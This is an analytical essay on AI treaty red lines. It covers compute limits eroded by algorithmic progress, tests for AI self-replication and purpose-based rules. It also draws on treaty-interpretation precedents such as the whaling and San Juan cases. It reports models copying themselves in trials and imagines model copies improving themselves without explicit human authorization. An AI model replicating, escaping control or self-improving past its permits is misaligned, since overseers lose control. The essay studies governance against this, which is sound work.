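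The people who know most about frontier AI mostly work for the companies that a technical body would regulate. Finke expects companies with a stake in AI to work hard to meet whatever condition would relax the limits, regardless of its purpose, and warns that others may try to keep the limits after they are no longer useful. Separating the experts who assess the evidence from the governments that decide, as the Montreal Protocol does, reduces the danger from companies. It does little about pressure from governments, because a Director-General who needs the support of both the US and China for a second term has a reason not to upset either.

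The IAEA's experience suggests that vague rules make this pressure worse. The University of Duisburg-Essen's *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* attributes many of the agency's difficulties to safeguards documents that lack detail. IAEA staff are supposed to make technical assessments, but where the texts are unclear, a state that dislikes the result can accuse them of taking sides. An AI body with the power to fill gaps in a definition would constantly face such accusations. Clear limits on what it may change would protect both its staff and the parties.

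Finally, an official who acts in a hurry can get a definition wrong. The Wassenaar Arrangement's members were in no particular hurry when they wrote their text on intrusion software, but they drafted it badly and it took four years to repair. A mistaken limit on AI training could halt medical or safety research across many countries overnight. Scher and colleagues also worry about overzealous restrictions, which is one reason they want the Council to review changes. The 30-day limit is a good safeguard because a mistaken order expires without anyone having to admit the mistake.

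But a well-founded order lapses after 30 days as easily as a mistaken one. Negotiators could reverse the default, so that an emergency change stays in force unless both governments vote to end it. A government that dislikes the order would then have to persuade the other one instead of waiting for the deadline. But an honest error would do much more harm, and one official would have real power over the two countries' most valuable technology. A longer period, such as 120 days, might be easier to accept and would at least match the time the draft gives states to move their chips. The United States and China have so far agreed on little more than a channel for AI safety, so even the 30-day version would be a large step for them.

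## Whether interpretation after entry into force can keep AI red lines meaningful

Negotiators who expect every treaty amendment to take years can instead write a red line in broad terms and let the parties decide later what it covers. How well this works depends partly on the kind of red line, because numerical thresholds, capability tests and rules about purpose go out of date at very different speeds.

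### A fixed limit on computation drifts

Since developers need less computation every year to reach a given ability, a fixed limit on training computation gradually lets in stronger models. If the computation they need falls by a factor of $g$ each year, a limit that starts at $L_0$ has to fall after $t$ years to

$$L(t) = \frac{L_0}{g^{t}}$$

to keep out the same models. If $g$ is 3, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves after two years what took 9 × 10²⁴ at the start, and the parties would have to cut the limit ninefold to hold the line.

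Algorithmic progress in LLMs used to be commonly estimated at threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes three figures, all roughly three- or fourfold. Two newer estimates are much higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold, and warns that the evidence is shoddy. The other estimate, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The table applies these rates to that draft's ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.

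| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10²⁴ FLOP can match after two years | Limit that would hold the line |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (Epoch AI, low end) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 3-fold (older estimates) | 9 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI, best guess) | 10²⁶ | 10²² |
| 50-fold (Epoch AI, high end) | 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

The best guess is that after two years the ban would have to start at 10²² FLOP, the level at which the draft now only begins to require approval. The largest group of chips that may go unmonitored can finish a run of that size in about a week. At the high end of the range, the ban would have to start at a lower level, which the same chips could reach in seven hours.

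The 60-fold figure is probably too high as a general rate. It measures how much less computation later models need to match the first model to reach a given level. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that the result depends mostly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient methods. But treaty parties still have to worry about this kind of catching up, since the first model to reach a dangerous ability may also be inefficient.

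Efficiency might also improve more slowly under a treaty. Epoch AI suggests that much of the measured progress comes from better data and from a few methods that help more in larger training runs. In one set of experiments, replacing an older type of neural network with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If that pattern holds, a cap on the size of runs would also reduce the gains from new methods.

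Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one, has the opposite effect. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the computation. Under a simple limit on training computation, the strongest models from before the treaty could serve as teachers, and the computation used to train them would not count toward the limit.

Negotiators could schedule cuts to the limit in advance, but Epoch AI's range implies a cut of anywhere from 4-fold to 2,500-fold after two years. So someone has to keep revising the number, and the parties can't do that through interpretation, because 10²⁴ can't be read as 10²². They can only reinterpret what counts towards the limit. For instance, if they agreed that generating a model's training data is part of training it, the same limit would permit less.

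### Tests of ability wear out

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a trained system can do. They limit computation instead because nobody can confidently predict a system's abilities before training it.

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao, signed a statement at a Beijing meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). One of the red lines in the statement is a well-known attempt to set a limit based on what AI can do. Under this red line, no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance".

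It is unclear how to test whether an AI model has crossed a red line against self-replication. In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models had made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials, and said the line had been crossed. Four months later, the UK's AI Security Institute published a broader test that included tasks such as renting servers and obtaining a model's weights. It concluded that current models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own.

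Both results can be right, because it is much easier for a model to copy itself with the necessary files at hand than to survive on rented computers. But the parties to a treaty with the Beijing wording would have had to choose between them. Under the Fudan test, states would have been in breach within a year because of publicly downloadable models that could not be recalled.

Companies have had similar trouble with their own danger thresholds. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced its threshold for autonomous replication with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Reaching it would prompt more testing instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. Thirteen months later the company released Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon METR estimated at 320 minutes. METR's measure differs from Anthropic's, but time horizons were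 doubling so quickly in that period that models would soon have passed any threshold set at a few hours of work.

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework, moving autonomous replication to a list of subjects for further research and ceasing to track persuasion as a category of severe risk. Companies may make such changes because they have learned which abilities matter and which they can measure or, less charitably, because thresholds become inconvenient as models approach them. Outsiders can rarely tell which explanation applies, and the parties to a treaty would have the same suspicions about each other.

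### A line drawn by purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention's basic definition has lasted better than either. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless it is meant for a permitted purpose, a rule Costanzi and Koblentz call the general-purpose criterion. The types and quantities a state holds must also fit that purpose. The criterion covered the Novichoks long before anyone listed them.

The lists omitted some agents even when their drafters wrote them broadly. Kelle estimates that the molecular families listed in June 2020 include about 300 billion possible structures, even without counting ring-shaped side chains. The agent used to poison Alexei Navalny that August was outside those families, but the general rule covered it as well.

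A rule about purpose makes disputes over intent likely. Kelle asks how the people who check compliance can know what someone intends to do with a chemical. The clause on types and quantities partly answers this question. A laboratory can plausibly hold a few grams of a nerve agent to test antidotes, but antidote testing would not explain a hundred kilograms.

A purpose-based red line can keep its meaning while a government evades questions about the facts, as Russia did after the Navalny poisoning. On 5 October 2021, the United Kingdom and 44 other states used the Convention's clarification procedure to put four questions to Russia. Two days later, Russia sent a long collection of documents that did not answer them and accused four European governments of misusing the Convention. In November, 55 states repeated the request but did not call for a challenge inspection.

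A court can judge purpose without knowing what anyone was thinking, as the International Court of Justice (ICJ) showed in a case about whaling. The whaling convention of 1946 lets governments permit the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic the season after it became bound by a moratorium on commercial whaling. The programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. Japan then started a second programme, which Australia challenged at the ICJ.

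In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, the ICJ decided whether Japan was killing whales for research by asking whether the programme's design was reasonable for its stated aims. Neither Japan's own view of the purpose nor the private motives of its officials could settle the question. The judges looked at how the programme chose its sample sizes, how the planned catch compared with the actual one, and how much science it produced. In March 2014 they ruled by 12 votes to 4 that the permits were not for research. Japan started another programme the following year and left the whaling convention in 2019.

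An AI commission could apply the same test. A company that said it was building self-copying systems to study how to contain them would have to show that the number of copies, their internet access and the company's published results fitted that aim.

The criterion transfers less well to AI that escapes human control, because an escape can happen without anyone intending it. A ban on AI *intended* to evade its operators would cover sabotage but not accidental escape, which worries many researchers more. A red line for such systems has to refer to what a developer could foresee, which is harder to prove than an excessive quantity of poison.

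Scher and colleagues avoid the need to prove intent by presuming it. Anyone who exceeds their limits without authorization "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". However, this makes the rule depend on numerical limits that go out of date. They also propose a list of permitted techniques. Above 10²² FLOP, developers may use only the methods on the list, so a new method stays forbidden until somebody adds it. If updates are slow, developers have to wait, whereas a list of banned methods would let them use new methods in the meantime.

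### What the parties may decide a word means

Article 31 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires interpreters to start from the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. Paragraph 3 also requires them to take into account any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's meaning, and any later practice that establishes such an agreement. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, spent years working out what this involves. Its 13 conclusions are in the annex to the UN General Assembly's *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018).

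Under the conclusions, a later agreement between the parties can narrow or widen the range of possible readings of a treaty. It need not be legally binding, as long as the parties know of it and accept it. A decision by a conference of the parties can count, whatever its form, if it expresses real agreement on the meaning. The 1996 statement that the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits the use of biological weapons looks like a good example. Clearer and more specific agreements also carry more weight, so guidance that describes a particular kind of AI system should count for more than a general declaration of concern.

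A government's silence can count as acceptance of another treaty party's practice when the circumstances call for a reaction. But when an expert body set up by the treaty issues an interpretation, silence cannot be presumed to mean acceptance. A technical panel on AI could therefore publish guidance every month, and governments that did not respond would not be bound by it.

Company conduct does not count as practice under the treaty, though it may help in assessing what states do. If every developer treated a certain system as permitted, that alone would not change the red line, but it might if their governments knew and approved.

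The boundary between interpretation and amendment is less precise. The Commission presumes that parties who adopt a reading mean to interpret the treaty, not to amend it, and adds that states have not generally recognized amendment through practice. But it gives no test for telling the two apart. In the Beijing wording, "copy" could plausibly include a smaller model that the system has trained to imitate it, but hardly a system that writes software for a customer, even if a worried government would find that reading useful.

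Some treaty terms can change meaning without a new agreement. An 1858 treaty gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of the San Juan River, which belongs to Nicaragua, "con objetos de comercio". Nicaragua argued that this meant carrying articles of trade, and that in 1858 commerce did not include services. Costa Rica wanted "commerce" to cover almost any contact between people, including visits by officials.

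The ICJ rejected both readings in *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009). It translated the phrase as "for the purposes of commerce" and gave "commerce" its present meaning, so the right now covers boats carrying paying tourists. The court reasoned that parties using a generic term in a treaty of unlimited duration must have known that its meaning was likely to change. But Costa Rica's reading would have covered nearly all navigation on the river, leaving the words "for the purposes of commerce" with almost no effect. Police boats generally remained outside the right.

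Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009) sums up the result as an obligation to update the word's meaning each time anyone applies the treaty, and reports that the lawyer Marko Milanovic found the court's method confused. In other cases, including one about a river boundary, the court has kept to the original meaning of words. AI negotiators who want the meaning of "improve" or "copy" to evolve would do better to say so in the treaty than hope a court presumes it.

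Majority votes carry less weight in interpreting a treaty than agreement among all its parties. In the whaling case, Australia relied on resolutions of the whaling commission that discouraged killing whales for research. The ICJ refused to treat these as an agreed interpretation because many of them had passed without the support of all parties, and in particular without Japan's. Those passed by consensus only asked governments to consider other methods. Japan still had a duty to cooperate and to give the recommendations due regard.

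The same reasoning weakens the 2021 vote on chemicals that act on the central nervous system, which the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention passed by 85 to 10. The conference has its own powers under the Convention, and the vote has political weight, but it does not show that the ten opposing states agreed to that interpretation of the treaty. On AI, a large majority could outvote the United States or China, but the treaty's meaning would remain unsettled for the country whose systems prompted the vote.

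The parties also could not count on judges to settle disputed terms quickly. Both ICJ cases took almost four years from application to judgment. The court can hear a case only if both sides consent. The United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never given its own.

### Governments that reinterpret on their own

On 6 October 1985 Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, said on television that the ABM Treaty allowed the United States to develop and test missile defences based on new technologies. Until then American officials had generally said the treaty did not allow this for defences in space, where Reagan hoped to put much of his planned missile shield.

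The dispute was over whether the 1972 ABM Treaty's ban on developing, testing or deploying space-based ABM systems covered new technologies such as lasers. The treaty defined an ABM system as one that counters long-range missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. On the traditional reading, these components were examples, so a laser that did the same job was also an ABM system. The State Department's legal adviser, Abraham Sofaer, defended a new "broad" reading, under which "currently consisting of" limited the definition to the technology of 1972. A separate agreed statement covered systems based on "other physical principles", and Sofaer argued that it restricted only their deployment.

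Allied governments and members of Congress objected. Eight days later Secretary of State George Shultz said the broad reading was justified but the programme would keep to the narrow one. In March 1987 Senator Sam Nunn, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, concluded after studying the record that the Senate had approved the narrow reading in 1972. Congress then refused to fund tests that went beyond it.

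The next year the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles on condition that the United States would not depart from the interpretation the President and the Senate shared at the time, unless the Senate or Congress agreed. In July 1993 the Clinton administration confirmed that the narrow reading of the ABM Treaty was correct, almost eight years after McFarlane's interview.

The treaty's commission did little to stop the reinterpretation. The Senate did much more, because it could compare the new reading with what officials had told it in 1972, and Congress controlled the funding. China's legislature has no record of restraining its government in this way. Congressional checks also hinder changes that would improve a treaty. The suspicion left by the reinterpretation probably hurt the 1997 statements on theatre missile defence, which never took effect.

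The guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime call for a strong presumption against exporting drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The United States asked the other members to relax this for slower drones, but they did not agree. In July 2020 it announced that it would treat drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as part of a less restricted category. No legislature stepped in, and the change opened the way to more sales of the Reaper. In September 2025 the United States went further and began to review exports of large drones much as it does those of crewed military aircraft.

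The American argument had some merit, because the members wrote the original rules for missiles in 1987, and a slow drone that lands and flies again has more in common with an aeroplane than with a missile. The guidelines are also not a treaty, and they leave each decision to the exporting government. But every other exporter can now cite the American exception to justify its own.

Both of these reinterpretations loosened a rule, as one should expect. A government can follow a stricter reading on its own, so it needs a new interpretation only to do something the old one seemed to forbid.

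### An AI system that no definition fits

To see how interpretation might work for AI, suppose a treaty of unlimited duration bans AI that significantly improves itself without explicit human authorization, one of the examples in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. An annex lists two kinds of system that count: models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP without a permit, and models that pass an agreed test of whether they can copy or retrain themselves. A technical panel advises a conference of the parties, which decides by consensus.

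A company then uses 20,000 copies of a model that predates the treaty to maintain software. Their weights never change. The copies write tools and instructions into a shared library, test them overnight and keep the ones that work best. A scheduling program written by the staff starts new copies when there is demand. After three months, the group can find and exploit software flaws that were far beyond the original model's abilities.

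Neither entry in the annex fits, because the copies cannot replicate or retrain themselves and no training has taken place. The draft by Scher and colleagues also defines a training run as a process that optimizes an AI's weights, and it excludes methods such as prompting from the techniques it restricts. They acknowledge that a new kind of AI could fall outside their definitions and would probably require an update.

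The broad rule does much better. "Improves" is a generic word in a treaty without an end date, so the reasoning in the San Juan case supports applying it to a group that improves through its library. The panel could compare the group with a single fresh copy on the same tasks and publish guidance on how large a gap counts as significant. It would have to set that threshold carefully, because almost any program that keeps notes gets better in some sense. If all such programs counted, "significantly" would have no effect, and the court objected to Costa Rica's reading for the same reason.

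A treaty body can act this quickly when its members want to. In December 2001, less than three months after the attacks of 11 September, the OPCW's Executive Council set up a working group on terrorism, although the Chemical Weapons Convention does not mention terrorists. Kelle regards this as a precedent for dealing with uses the drafters did not foresee. The broad rule would also apply to the next unforeseen system, perhaps one that buys access to other companies' models and combines them, without anyone needing to add it to the annex.

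But guidance would probably come too late for this first system. The panel would have to learn that the library existed, test the group and consult governments, while the group was already finding flaws. The library is mostly text and code, so a single leak could give much of the new ability to anyone running a similar model, and even a correct ruling could not undo that.

The company could also complain that nobody had warned it. Its lawyers had read the annex and found nothing that applied, and its engineers had approved the overnight tests and took that approval to be explicit human authorization. The treaty binds states, which have to enforce it on companies through their own laws. Many legal systems do not allow punishment under a rule too vague for people to know what it forbids, and an American court could throw out a prosecution for that reason.

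This objection is strong against a fine or a prison sentence but weaker against an order to stop. A regulator can order the company to shut the group down without punishing it for the past three months. The treaty could also let developers ask the panel in advance and rely on its answer, as taxpayers in many countries can ask the tax authorities about a planned transaction. That would help honest companies, but not those that avoid asking because they expect the answer to be no.

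A deadlock would be harder to deal with. Suppose the company is American and its government accepts the engineers' approval as authorization, but China does not. The conference can't reach consensus, so the group keeps running, and Chinese companies soon build their own. If both governments knowingly tolerate such systems for a few years and nobody objects, their conduct may count as practice showing that the treaty allows these systems. The red line would then have narrowed without any government proposing the change. A party can easily guard against this by objecting promptly and in public, but the objection will not stop the systems.

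Even an attempt to restate an existing rule can fail. Kelle recommended that the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention reaffirm and clarify the general-purpose criterion at their May 2023 review conference, but the conference ended without an agreed final document.

In the hypothetical case, the broad rule covers the system but still fails to stop it in time. That failure depends mostly on whether the company can keep running the system while the parties argue. If it can, its government has little reason to hurry. Requiring the company to pause any large system of a new kind until the panel answers would make delay cost the company money, which would give its government a reason to settle the question.

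The list of permitted techniques in the draft by Scher and colleagues works roughly this way, but only for training. To cover the invented system, a treaty would need a similar rule for running AI on large clusters of chips. The draft already provides for monitoring those clusters.

The burden would also fall on many harmless products, and a country could use the panel's power to delay against a rival. The draft's double approval of training runs has the same weakness, since either the United States or China could hold up the other's companies by doing nothing. A deadline after which silence counts as permission would limit that power, but it would also let a dangerous system through whenever the panel had more cases than it could examine.
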